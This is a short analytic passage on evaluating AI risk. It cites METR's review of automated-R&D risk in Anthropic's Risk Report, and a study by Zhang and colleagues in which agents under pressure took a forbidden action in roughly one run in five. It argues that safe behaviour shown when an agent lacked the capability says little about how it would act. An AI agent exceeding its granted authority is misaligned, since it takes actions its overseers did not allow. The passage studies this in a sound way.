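Capabilities are growing quickly enough to make this a practical concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR examined whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic notes as a limitation of its report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

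Limited capability can't explain all of the good behaviour. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the forbidden action was always technically possible and the agents were under pressure to take it, yet they stayed within their authority in about four runs out of five. An agent needs no special ability to pay a $40 bill twice, so a year without duplicate payments is evidence that it handles small bills well. But if the agent was never able to change suppliers' bank details, we can learn almost nothing from that year about whether it would leave them alone if it could.
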